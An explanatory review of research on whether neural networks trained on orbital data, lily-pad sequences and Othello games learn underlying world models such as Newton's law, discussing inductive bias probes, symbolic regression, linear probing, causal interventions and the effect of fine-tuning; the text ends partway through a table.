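In the second test, the network had to predict only the strength of the force, but across 10,000 systems, each with one star and one planet. It trained on 9,000 of them and on two labelled positions from each of the other 1,000. Those two labels make the task possible without knowing either mass. For example, if the force is 8 units at distance 1, Newton's law gives 2 units at distance 2, whatever the masses are. But the network has to store something about each system in its weights during fine-tuning, which is harder than reading the labels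 directly.

The researchers then used symbolic regression to search for a formula behind the predicted forces, separately for five random samples that they call galaxies:

| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
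| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |

None of the five formulas resembles Newton's law, and three do not contain the distance. The same procedure returned m₁m₂/r² for all five samples when applied to the oracle's predictions, so the search can find the right formula when the predictions are good.

The results support the conclusion that the predicted forces did not follow any stable, simple rule in terms of mass and distance. Vafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, which may read too much into the formulas. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, so its weights did not change between them. The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 can only take values between about 0.54 and 1, whatever the masses are, while distance alone can change the true force by a factor of thousands in these systems. Formulas that stay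 almost constant look more like the result of a failed search than a different law of gravity.

Researchers disagree about why the networks did not recover Newton's law. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to dividing space into bins and to giving the network a long stretch of past positions. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed physical knowledge the network already had.

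### Two bodies of similar mass

Vafa and colleagues also tried an easier setting. They trained a new transformer on ten million two-body systems, with masses drawn from the same range, and measured positions from the pair's centre of mass. Both bodies in such a system move noticeably, and the ratio of their distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses. The probe was also easier, because the network saw two labelled points from each orbit and only had to predict the labels for the rest of that orbit.

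It still fell well short of the oracle. Symbolic regression on its force predictions gave m₁/exp(r), which the researchers call nonsensical. This formula is closer to Newton's law than the other five, since the force grows with one of the masses and weakens with distance. But it omits the other mass and has the force weaken at the wrong rate. Doubling the distance should always divide the force by 4, but in this formula it divides the force by about 2.7 when the distance goes from 1 to 2, and by about 22,000 when it goes from 10 to 20.

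The first network's data hardly revealed the planets' masses, which was the best excuse for its failure. This variant removes that problem, yet the network still did not behave as if it used Newton's state.

### A small test of language models from 2025

The same study also briefly tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models that were current in mid-2025. The researchers could not fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force's strength, without being told what those values measured. It then had to fill in the remaining values.

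Most of the predictions were poor. In an earlier version of the paper, Vafa and colleagues reported that symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude Sonnet 4. These formulas are weak evidence about what the models had learned. In three of the five systems, the true force varied by about a tenth or less, while its typical strength differed by a factor of 15 between systems. A formula containing only a mass can match the five typical strengths fairly well and miss only the small changes within each system.

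The prompt did not say that the outcome was a force, so the models also had to identify it as one before they could apply Newton's law, which was certainly in their training data. A model could fail to identify the force even if it had learned the law.

The 2025 results are also a poor guide to what current models can do. Anthropic (2026) describes a particle physics case in which GPT-5.2 Pro simplified a series of complicated expressions, spotted a pattern and conjectured a general formula that the human researchers had not found. Another version of GPT-5.2 then proved the formula in about 12 hours. This task differs from the orbit test in that it started from exact expressions instead of rounded coordinates.

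### Lily pads and Othello

To see whether the problem was specific to orbits, Vafa and colleagues applied the finite version of the probe to two simpler domains. MIT compares the first to a frog that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" with every move along a row of lily pads. A listener who knows the frog starts on the first pad can always work out where it is. The state is the frog's position, and the researchers varied the number of pads from two to five.

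They trained five kinds of network on sequences of such calls. One was a transformer, which can use all earlier symbols at once. The other four (an RNN, an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2) process one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. The networks had a strong bias towards the true state when there were few pads, but the bias weakened as the row got longer. With five pads, the LSTM scored 0.78 for respecting state and 0.92 for distinguishing it, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68.

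In the same setting, each network's top-ranked move was legal 100% of the time. A program that always predicted "stay" would do equally well, because "stay" is legal on every pad.

Othello has no such safe move, so the legal-move rates there, between 99.2% and 99.9%, are much more informative. The table compares each pretrained network with one of the same design that went through the same fine-tuning from random weights. The last column gives accuracy on a new question, whether black or white has more discs.

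| Network | Top move legal | Respecting state, untrained → pretrained | Distinguishing state, untrained → pretrained | Accuracy on the new question, untrained → pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
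| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that these networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. Most strikingly, after the transformer was trained on 20 million games, its predictions respected the board no better than those of a network trained on no games, and they distinguished boards less well. Yet the same kind of training raised the transformer's accuracy on the new question from 75.4% to 95.6%. It also raised accuracy on whether black has more discs in the top half of the board than in the bottom half (from 85.5% to 96.5%) and on whether black has more discs along the edges (from 96.7% to 99.6%).

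### Why the two Othello results can both be true

The probe differs from the new questions in how the answers depend on the board. When the task is to count discs, similar boards usually have the same answer, because changing one disc rarely changes the majority. In the probe, a separate coin toss decides the answer for each board, so the answers for two boards that differ by one disc are unrelated. After only 100 examples, a person who read every disc correctly might still guess that similar boards have similar answers, and would then score lower on distinguishing state.

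This explanation does not apply to the other measure. A model should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, however it generalises between boards. The pretrained transformer's score of 0.70 shows that it often did not. Something besides the board, perhaps the order of the moves, influenced its answers.

The untrained transformer's score of 0.71 cannot come from knowledge of Othello. It probably arises because the network comes fairly close to ignoring the order of moves. Discs never leave the board, so two sequences can only reach the same position if they contain the same moves in a different order. A network that ignored order would therefore respect state perfectly. The untrained transformer's attention mixes all the moves together, whereas an untrained RNN processes them one after another and scores only 0.23. The researchers foresaw part of this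 problem and used openings that all consisted of the same ten moves in different orders. But they also tested shorter sequences taken from the start of these openings, which can contain different moves. The untrained transformer is therefore a stronger baseline than it looks, and a pretrained network that fails to beat it may still have learned something about the board.

The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. More examples led it to separate inputs more, including inputs it should have kept together. The number of fine-tuning steps mattered much less.

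Vafa and colleagues argue that the probe still has practical value, because networks that do better on it also do better on the new questions about the board. They combine each network's two scores into a ratio, respecting / (1 − distinguishing). They report correlations between this ratio and accuracy of 0.48 for the majority question, 0.65 for the two halves and 0.96 for the edges, but omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives almost exactly the same sizes, and all three are negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to be less accurate.

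The reason is that the ratio becomes very large when the second score is close to 1, as it is for a network whose answers are erratic. The untrained RNN has a ratio of about 23, five times higher than any other network's, and some of the lowest accuracies. The correlations stay negative even without that network. The score for respecting state is a better guide on its own. Pretraining raised both that score and the accuracy on all three questions in every design except the transformer, though this is much weaker support than a correlation of 0.96 would be.

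### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If the networks do not extrapolate from the full board, they may be using something coarser. Vafa and colleagues proposed that the networks group together boards that allow the same next moves. This would make sense for a network trained only to predict the next move, because the correct prediction is the same for every board in a group.

To test the idea, the researchers split the pairs of inputs with different boards into two sets, according to whether the boards had the same legal moves, and calculated the score for distinguishing state separately for each:

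D₌ = 1 − average of [m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over different boards with the same legal moves

D≠ = 1 − average of [m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over different boards with different legal moves

If the proposal is right, D₌ should be lower than D≠. It was lower in all five kinds of network, and for the transformer, D₌ was 0.46 and D≠ was 0.63. The lily pads showed the same pattern. On a row of five, the three middle pads all allow every move, and the networks confused those three with one another more often than they confused other pairs.

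A second experiment supported the same conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. When a predicted board contained mistakes, it often still had exactly the same legal moves as the true one, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to determine which moves were legal.

The evidence fits the proposal, but it does not separate the effect of shared legal moves from that of general similarity. Boards with the same legal moves probably tend to resemble each other in other ways. For example, the three middle lily pads are 1.3 steps apart on average, and the other pairs of pads are 2.3 steps apart, so a network that confused neighbouring pads would also produce a gap. Ruling this out would take pairs of boards that are equally similar, some with the same legal moves and some with different ones.

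This result is also compatible with the earlier studies that found and edited a board inside Othello-GPT. A network can compute the board to work out which moves are legal, yet rely mainly on the list of legal moves when fine-tuned on a new task. If so, it still applies a human concept to new tasks, but that concept is the set of legal moves rather than the board the researchers were looking for.

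### How far the orbit result reaches

Some commentators drew much larger conclusions. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* took the changing force laws to mean that AI models are "inherently ill-equipped" to recover world models. It also notes that the orbit network was about ten thousand times smaller than the largest language models of the time, which is one reason for caution. Vafa told MIT that the team was asking whether such models have made the leap from predictions to world models "so far", not whether they can.

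The original failure applies to one way of training a network, not to neural networks in general. Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation in 2023 from a neural network trained on orbits, after building Newton's laws of motion into its design. Milder changes to training may also help. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) used a transformer of almost the same size with the same 7,000 bins, and fine-tuned it on 25 force labels per orbit. In some versions, they added a training objective that encouraged the network's representation of each body to change consistently as the body moved. They report that this improved force learning in some of their comparisons, depending on how the network represented positions.

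Vafa and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their probe, which is that it tested only the world model they proposed. Even for that one network, it therefore tested for Newton's state and not for Kepler's.

How the state is described matters more for orbits than for board games. Board games have a finite set of states, so the probe depends only on which inputs share a state. For orbits, it also depends on which quantities describe the state, because the outputs were weighted sums of masses, positions and velocities. A planet's velocity is one of the simplest possible outputs for a learner that uses these Newtonian quantities, but it is a complicated function of an ellipse's shape and the planet's place on it. A network that represented orbits as ellipses could therefore predict them very accurately and still score badly on this probe.

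## Why an orbit model learns ellipses or forces

A network can forecast an orbit in at least two ways. A Keplerian solution fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues the curve. A Newtonian solution computes the gravitational force from the current state and uses it to calculate the next position. Liu and colleagues first had to change the format of the coordinates. They then obtained networks that appear to use one method or the other by changing how many past positions a transformer receives.

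### Coordinates cut into bins

The orbit network that Vafa and colleagues trained stores a separate list of 768 numbers for each of its 7,000 coordinate bins. The lists start out random, so those for neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those for distant bins, and the network has to learn from data which positions are close together.

Liu and colleagues used the released network to fit a linear probe from these lists to the true coordinates. R² was about 0.86 for both x and y, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average. If every bin counts equally, the typical error is about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters, roughly one for each quarter of the circle, with little order inside each.

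Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, because the force depends on the distance r = √(x² + y²), and computing r requires accurate coordinates. That conclusion is too strong, because the network forecasts orbits far more precisely than 11 AU and so must have the positions in some form. Since each bin has its own list, later layers can learn separately what to do with each one. Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store the map non-linearly. A more cautious reading is that what the network learns about one bin does not automatically carry over to the next, which makes a single formula such as 1/r² harder to learn than many local rules.

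To find out when a good map does form, they trained small transformers on a simpler problem, a point swinging back and forth along a line. The share of variation that the probe missed closely followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training symbols. Doubling the number of bins makes the missed share about 2.5 times larger, while doubling the data makes it only 2.2 times smaller. With 7,000 bins, the gains slowed as the data grew towards 100 million symbols, and cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more. Fewer bins also mean coarser forecasts, however, so the best number depends on the amount of data.

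Binning also makes the force hard to detect from a few recent positions. Over a week, the Sun's gravity moves Earth about 2.2 million kilometres away from where it would be if it had kept the previous week's speed and direction, which is almost exactly the width of one bin. For Neptune, the shift is about 900 times smaller. A network that reads weekly positions in these bins therefore has to rely on a longer stretch of the orbit, whatever its internal map looks like.

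### Continuous coordinates and noise

Vafa and colleagues tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes nearby positions similar from the start, but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up over a long forecast. Each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so a small error takes the network slightly outside the situations it was trained on. Bins limit this buildup because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of values.

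The test used simulated planets orbiting a star fixed at the origin. Each network received 50 positions and generated the next 50. Networks trained on exact coordinates often predicted that the planet would fall into the star or fly off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training, while keeping the correct next position as the target, taught the networks to recover from imperfect inputs. A noise level of 0.1 worked best, and the orbits had average radii of roughly 0.5 to 2.

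With the best noise level and number of bins, continuous coordinates gave more accurate forecasts than bins at every dataset size. Without noise, bins could be more accurate when the dataset was large. Vafa and colleagues used a very large dataset, so this may well be why they preferred bins.

### Two past positions or a hundred

Continuous coordinates and noise made the forecasts reliable, but the networks did not represent the force precisely until Liu and colleagues shortened the context, the stretch of past positions that a network can use. They fitted linear probes at many points inside each network and kept the best score for each quantity. For the force, they probed its strength and two components. For the ellipse, they probed half its length, half its width, and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the star and is longer for more elongated orbits.

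| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a context of 100 positions, the probes left about 10% of the variation in the force unexplained, roughly 100 times as much as with two positions (about 0.1%). As the context grew from two positions to 100, the ellipse gradually became easier to recover and the force harder.

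Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. Force determines acceleration, which is the rate of change of velocity, and velocity is the rate of change of position. The equation of motion is therefore second-order, meaning that it contains a rate of change of a rate of change. A planet's position and velocity at one moment determine its whole future path, and two positions a short time apart provide both. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

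r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² × a(r(t)), with a(r) = −GM r/|r|³

Here r is the planet's position measured from the star, M is the star's mass and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the effect of gravity.

With GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the values Liu and colleagues used, a planet on a circle of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199) in the next. Gravity pulls it towards the star with an acceleration of 1, which changes the first coordinate by −0.04 and gives (0.980, 0.199). This matches the true position to three decimal places.

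This works only because every planet in their simulations orbits a star of the same mass. A network can work out the planet's velocity from two positions but not the star's mass, so it can compute the acceleration only if it learned the value of GM in training. When the mass varies, the network needs at least a third position to work out the acceleration and, from that, GM. The stars in Vafa and colleagues' data differed in mass, so shortening the context to two positions would not have fixed their network, even with continuous coordinates.

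The probe scores also show only which quantities each network has put into an easily readable form, not whether it uses them to make predictions. In these simulations, the force depends only on the planet's current position, which both networks receive, and two exact positions are enough to calculate the ellipse. The next section examines whether the networks use these quantities.

### Why accuracy does not favour Newton

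The networks with longer contexts made smaller errors, especially when predicting far ahead. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. If each position is off by about 0.1, the straight-line estimate 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) is off by about 0.22, more than five times the contribution of gravity in the example above. A curve fitted through 100 positions averages out much of that error.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the Newtonian approach, because the longer context also supplies more information. A program that used all 100 positions to estimate the planet's current position and velocity, then stepped forward using the force, should also forecast accurately. So the result does not show that ellipses are inherently better for forecasting, but a researcher who chose the network with the lowest error would still get the Keplerian one.

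Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that learning ellipses instead of forces need not be a failure, because several world models can fit the same task equally well. Most people can predict where a thrown ball will land without solving Newton's equations, perhaps by extending its curved path. The joint paper is much harsher, describing fitting curves to past data as "effectively memorizing the training distribution". That description undersells Kepler's ellipse, which is a general rule with a few adjustable quantities and applies to orbits that were never in the training data. A network that has learned it has missed the intended abstraction, Newton's law, but has still found a concept that astronomers recognise and use.

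Vafa told MIT that the advantage of Newton's ideas is that they carry over to new tasks. Liu and colleagues likewise speculate that a network with a Newtonian solution would cope with situations far outside its training data. Their Newtonian network would probably fail one of the simplest tests of this kind. If the star became twice as heavy, the network could not detect the change from the two positions and would keep applying the old force.

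It is also unclear whether the original orbit network is Keplerian. Liu suggests in a commentary that it is, while acknowledging that the commentary skips over the details of the bins. But the evidence for ellipses comes from new networks with continuous coordinates. In the conference version of the paper, Liu and colleagues say that a world model can form only if nearby positions have similar representations, which would rule out both a Keplerian and a Newtonian model in the original network.

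### Building in the laws of motion

Liu and colleagues present their changes as simple, general assumptions that contain little knowledge of the law to be learned. But a context of two positions encodes the important fact that the equations of mechanics are second-order. Someone studying an unknown system might not know this, and would have chosen the longer context if they had gone by forecast accuracy.

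Other researchers have supplied much more. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used real positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals over 30 years. They trained a graph network, which treats the bodies as points and every pair of bodies as a connection between two points. It makes a prediction in four steps:

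1. For each of the 465 pairs, a small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body, and outputs a force.
2. The design applies that force to one body and its exact opposite to the other, as Newton's third law requires.
3. It adds up all the forces on each body.
4. It divides the total by the body's adjustable number to get an acceleration, as in Newton's second law, F = ma.

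Training adjusted the small network and the 31 numbers together until the accelerations matched the real ones. The researchers then used symbolic regression to look for a formula that reproduced the small network's forces. Among more than 100 million candidates, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law, with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r².

The adjustable numbers turned out to be the masses because the built-in laws largely determine them. If two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, their accelerations are inversely proportional to their masses. The Moon accelerates towards Earth about 81 times as strongly as Earth accelerates towards the Moon, so Earth's number has to be about 81 times the Moon's. The estimates were off by 9.1% on average, with the largest errors for bodies such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons and hardly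 affect anything else in the data. After the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula also forecast orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions began to drift after several months.

So the researchers supplied the idea of force, how forces combine and how they produce motion. They gave the network only displacements, so its predictions could not depend on where the solar system is, and trained it on randomly rotated copies of the data so that direction would not matter either. They left open the masses, the strength of gravity, and how the force depends on distance and mass.

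Even the dependence on distance was not completely open. The network received distances and produced forces on a logarithmic scale, on which the inverse-square law becomes a straight line:

log F = constant − 2 log r

A logarithmic scale favours laws in which force varies as a power of distance, because it turns them into straight lines, which are about the easiest thing for a network to learn. Lemos and colleagues introduced the scale because the distances and forces cover an enormous range, and they acknowledge that it helped. They say the discovery was possible only because of the assumptions they built in, particularly the two laws of motion and spherical symmetry.

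This is still a substantial result, since the network had to find the exponent and the masses from real data. But it answers a narrower question than the transformer experiments. It shows that a network can fill in a missing force law when given the rest of Newtonian mechanics, whereas Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network would arrive at that framework from positions alone. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) also points out that researchers who build in a physical assumption too rigidly may suppress the effect they hope to find. For example, a network that always makes forces equal and opposite could never discover a case in which they are not.

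### Physical quantities as training targets

A milder option is to leave the network's design alone and train it to report a physical quantity alongside its forecasts. Christou and colleagues tried this with angular momentum, which for a planet at position (x, y) relative to its star, moving at relative velocity (v_x, v_y), is

L = μ(x v_y − y v_x)

where μ is a mass calculated from the masses of both bodies. L stays constant along an orbit, which is the modern form of Kepler's second law, that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The simulator supplied the correct values during training. The network did not use its reports of L when forecasting, so any improvement had to come from changes in the rest of the network.

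Each network received 32 past positions for each body and forecast the next 128. In the original three training runs, the average squared error fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU². The researchers later added two more runs and a control, in which the extra target was a quantity that changes along the orbit (it depends on how fast the planet is approaching the star or moving away from it):

| Squared error (AU²) | No extra target | Angular momentum | Changing quantity |
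| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1 | 2.97 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Run 2 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Run 3 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Run 4 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Run 5 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 9.22 |
| Median | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Angular momentum helped in all five runs, but most of the large average improvement comes from run 1, where the ordinary network did unusually badly. The median error fell by only about 29%. Angular momentum helped more than the changing quantity in only three of the five runs, so the experiment provides little evidence that the benefit comes from conservation in particular.

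Some of the benefit may come from extra information, since calculating angular momentum requires masses and velocities that the ordinary network never receives. When Christou and colleagues gave both networks those values as inputs, training on angular momentum still lowered the average error from 0.23 to 0.14, but it helped in only three of five runs. The angular momentum of the predicted orbits, which should stay constant, also drifted far more than without this training.

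Supplying the force as a target worked even worse, raising the average error over three runs from 1.08 to 4.88 AU². The results varied so much between runs that the size of the increase means little, but at least in these runs, training a network to report the correct force did not reliably improve its forecasts.

Forecasts can also improve without the physics becoming easier to recover from the network. In another version, Christou and colleagues added a component that calculates a candidate next movement for each body from its distance to the other bodies and their relative motion. The forecast error was 0.06 AU² with the component and 0.20 AU² in a similar network without it. But linear probes for acceleration had an error of about 0.99 on both frozen networks, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. In contrast, Internò and colleagues report that they could read the inverse-square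 pattern from a frozen network in their own replication of the orbit experiment.

Like Lemos and colleagues' graph network, the added component works with pairs of bodies, but it does not include the laws of motion. It also failed badly when the number of bodies changed from that in the training systems, which all had one planet. When the researchers added a second planet that exerted no pull on the first, the error for the first planet rose from 0.62 to more than 4,000 AU², although its true orbit was the same. Assuming that the planet never moved would have given an error of about 5 AU².

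### Kepler's third law in a network's frequencies

In *JEPA-Anything*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) built much less physics into their network and found a pattern that matches one of Kepler's laws. Their method is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), so the network learns to predict its own representation of a missing or future part of the data instead of the raw data. They split that representation into several non-overlapping parts and used the same approach for images, cells, weather and other subjects.

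Cui and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbital positions and velocities without physical labels. They then measured the frequencies at which the network's internal activity repeated and compared them with the sizes of the orbits. By Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its semi-major axis a, which is half the length of the ellipse. Frequency is one divided by the period, so it is proportional to a^(−3/2), and a graph of log frequency against log a has a slope of −1.5. For the network's frequencies, Cui and colleagues found a slope of −1.4991 in the one run they analysed.

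The precision is weak evidence that the network learned the law. A planet's position and velocity repeat once per orbit, so almost anything a network computes from them will repeat at the same rate, even if its weights are random. The simulated planets obey Kepler's third law, and the researchers supplied the semi-major axes for the graph. Any representation that preserves the timing of the orbit should therefore give a slope close to −1.5. To credit the network with more, one would have to show that an untrained network or the raw coordinates gave a worse result.

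Kepler's third law also follows from Newton's law of gravitation, so even if the network had learned the third law, the slope could not distinguish a Keplerian solution from a Newtonian one.

### Data that ellipses cannot fit

Researchers can also make a model more likely to learn Newton's law by changing its training data. The transformers above trained only on exact ellipses, which a Keplerian solution fits perfectly. Liu recommends training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where continuing a simple curve no longer works but Newton's laws still apply.

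The real solar system contains such cases. The Sun pulls on the Moon about twice as strongly as Earth does, and no single ellipse describes the resulting path exactly. Lemos and colleagues' graph network had to fit motion of this kind, while the transformers' training data included none. The network's success may therefore come partly from its data as well as from its built-in laws, and comparing it with the transformers cannot show how much each contributed. Training a transformer with no built-in laws of motion on planets and moons that pull on one another would be a more direct test.

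## Whether a concept found by a probe is one the network uses

Liu and colleagues read the gravitational force almost perfectly from a two-position transformer, which showed that the force was available inside the network. A probe result like this might support three claims. The weakest is that some function, however complicated, can compute the force from the activations. A stronger claim is that the network encodes the force simply, so that a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover it. The strongest is that the network uses the force, so that its forecast would change if the encoded force changed.

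Being able to compute a concept from a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it. Around a fixed sun, the force on a planet of given mass depends only on its position. With GM = 1, a planet at (1.2, 0.9) is at distance 1.5, and the force on it is 1/1.5², or about 0.44 per unit of mass. A probe flexible enough to square, add and divide can compute this force from the two coordinates. It would therefore find the force in any network that represents position, and also in a plain list of coordinates, which contains no theory of gravity.

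Even a linear probe can recover a force the network hasn't computed if the data are too narrow. On a circular orbit of radius 1, the force vector is (−x, −y), so multiplying the raw coordinates by −1 gives the force exactly. On a circle of radius 2 the right weight is −1/8, so no single weight works for both circles. If a linear probe recovers the force across many different orbits, the layers between the input and the probe must have done the non-linear part of the calculation.

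### Safeguards

The most common safeguard is to keep the probe simple. Hewitt and Liang proposed another in 2019, called a control task. Researchers replace the true values with random ones, fixed for each type of input, and fit the same kind of probe. If the probe does nearly as well on the random values, its success with the real quantity may reflect its own capacity to memorise.

Researchers can also fit the probe to the raw inputs and to an untrained network. The untrained network is a useful comparison because its random weights already mix the inputs in non-linear ways, which a linear probe can exploit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different activations to different inputs. A flexible enough probe could therefore, in principle, compute any function of the input from an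 untrained transformer's activations.

None of these comparisons shows whether the network uses the quantity. As Vafa and colleagues point out, a probe may be able to read several descriptions of the state from the same activations, but this does not show which one the network uses. For example, Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of an orbit can each be calculated from the other.

Causal interventions test directly whether the network uses a concept, and their results don't always agree with the probe's. *ORION* (2026) trained transformers with the correct state of a multi-step computation as an extra target. The state remained readable even on computations longer than those in training. But deleting the directions that carried it reduced accuracy no more than deleting the same number of random directions, contrary to the paper's preregistered hypothesis.

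*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar test that succeeded. A transformer trained on the behaviour of interacting agents represented each agent's beliefs linearly. When the researchers replaced these representations with those from a different sequence, the transformer predicted that sequence's continuation almost as well as it normally predicted the continuation of the sequence it was given.

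A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the direction that a probe uses to read a quantity may be the wrong one for changing it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this in a model that controls a robot. Shifting the activations along the plain probe direction produced at most three quarters of the intended effect, and using one fixed direction for every situation often moved the quantity the wrong way. Calculating how the model's output layers would respond to each shift gave better results.

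### When a causal test becomes trivial

Successful interventions can mislead too. Many researchers now say that a network implements an algorithm if changing a value inside the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm, a relation they call causal abstraction. Since a variable is rarely stored in a single neuron, they first train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activations so that one block of numbers represents the variable. They then replace that block with the one from another input, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network.

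Sutter and colleagues tried this on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right continuation is "Juana". Their proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. If the researchers replace its value with the one from a sentence where the first-named person is the giver, the algorithm outputs "Kristi". The test is whether the network does the same.

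The experiments used language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the larger ones had learned the task. With a flexible, non-linear alignment map, the swaps had the predicted effect nearly every time, even in models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's progress during training.

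A theorem in the same paper explains why flexible maps succeed so easily. It assumes, along with a few milder conditions, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any required output. Under these assumptions, a perfect alignment map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. Because the activations identify the input, the map can compute the algorithm's answer and then set the activations to make the network produce it, so the map carries out the algorithm instead of the network.

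Causal tests can still be informative despite the theorem, which guarantees only that such a map exists. The map may work only for the inputs used to build it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names absent from the maps' training data, agreement was low. The theorem is also a much weaker objection to the edits to Othello boards, which added a fixed vector to the activations and so left little room for the edit itself to compute the answer. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be allowed to be, and the same problem is unsolved for probes.

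### Reading the orbit network without changing it

In February 2026, Internò and colleagues argued that the inductive bias probe may have greatly underestimated how much physics Vafa and colleagues' orbit network had learned, because fine-tuning had destroyed the knowledge it was meant to reveal.

Their alternative leaves the network frozen. They record its activations at one layer and fit a linear probe that maps the activations at each time step to a physical quantity at the next. The same probe weights have to work at every step, and the test systems have parameters outside the range used to train the network. They then use symbolic regression to find a formula for the probe's readings.

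In the replication of the orbit experiment, the frozen probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force across 50 test sets and were off by 24.5% on average. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05 and the error 81.5%. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached a correlation of only 0.45. In the early layers, a small neural network could extract the force better than a linear probe could, but by the transformer's tenth block the linear probe did just as well.

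Internò and colleagues compared the network's activations on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning. They used centred kernel alignment, a measure of similarity that is 1 if two sets of activations have the same geometry, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity stayed near 1 in the early blocks but fell below 0.2 in the deep ones, where the weights had changed by only about 10%. Among the neurons whose weights had changed most, the highest correlation of any single neuron with the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, but the highest correlation with mass did not fall.

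They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun and most of the forces were close to their maximum. Earth's orbit, for instance, is so close to circular that the Sun's weakest pull on Earth is about 94% of its strongest. A network can therefore predict the strength of the force quite well without using distance.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning changed the deep layers, but weaker evidence that it erased the force. A fall of 0.15 in a correlation is a partial loss, and low similarity shows that the geometry changed, not whether a probe could still recover the force. The main comparison also mixes the effect of fine-tuning with that of the training data, because the frozen probe was trained on 10,000 varied systems and the fine-tuned network on a much narrower set. Fitting the frozen probe to the narrow set would separate the two effects.

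Narrow data also can't explain all of the original failure, because Vafa and colleagues got their strange force formulas after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with widely varying star masses.

### Whether the probe found an inverse-square law

Internò and colleagues say that their probe recovered the inverse-square law, but a correlation of 0.91 does not establish that. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 2, a straight line that simply falls with distance has a correlation of 0.96 with 1/r². (Between 1 and 10, it drops to 0.69, so a wide range of distances makes the test much more demanding.)

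Christou and colleagues found a similar problem with scores for the direction of the force. For one elongated orbit, they replaced all of a network's force predictions with their average, so the predicted force always pointed the same way. The score rose from 0.37 to 0.39.

The formulas should be more informative than the correlation. Internò and colleagues list three for the frozen probe, from simplest to most complex:

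| Formula for the force | How it changes with distance |
| --- | --- |
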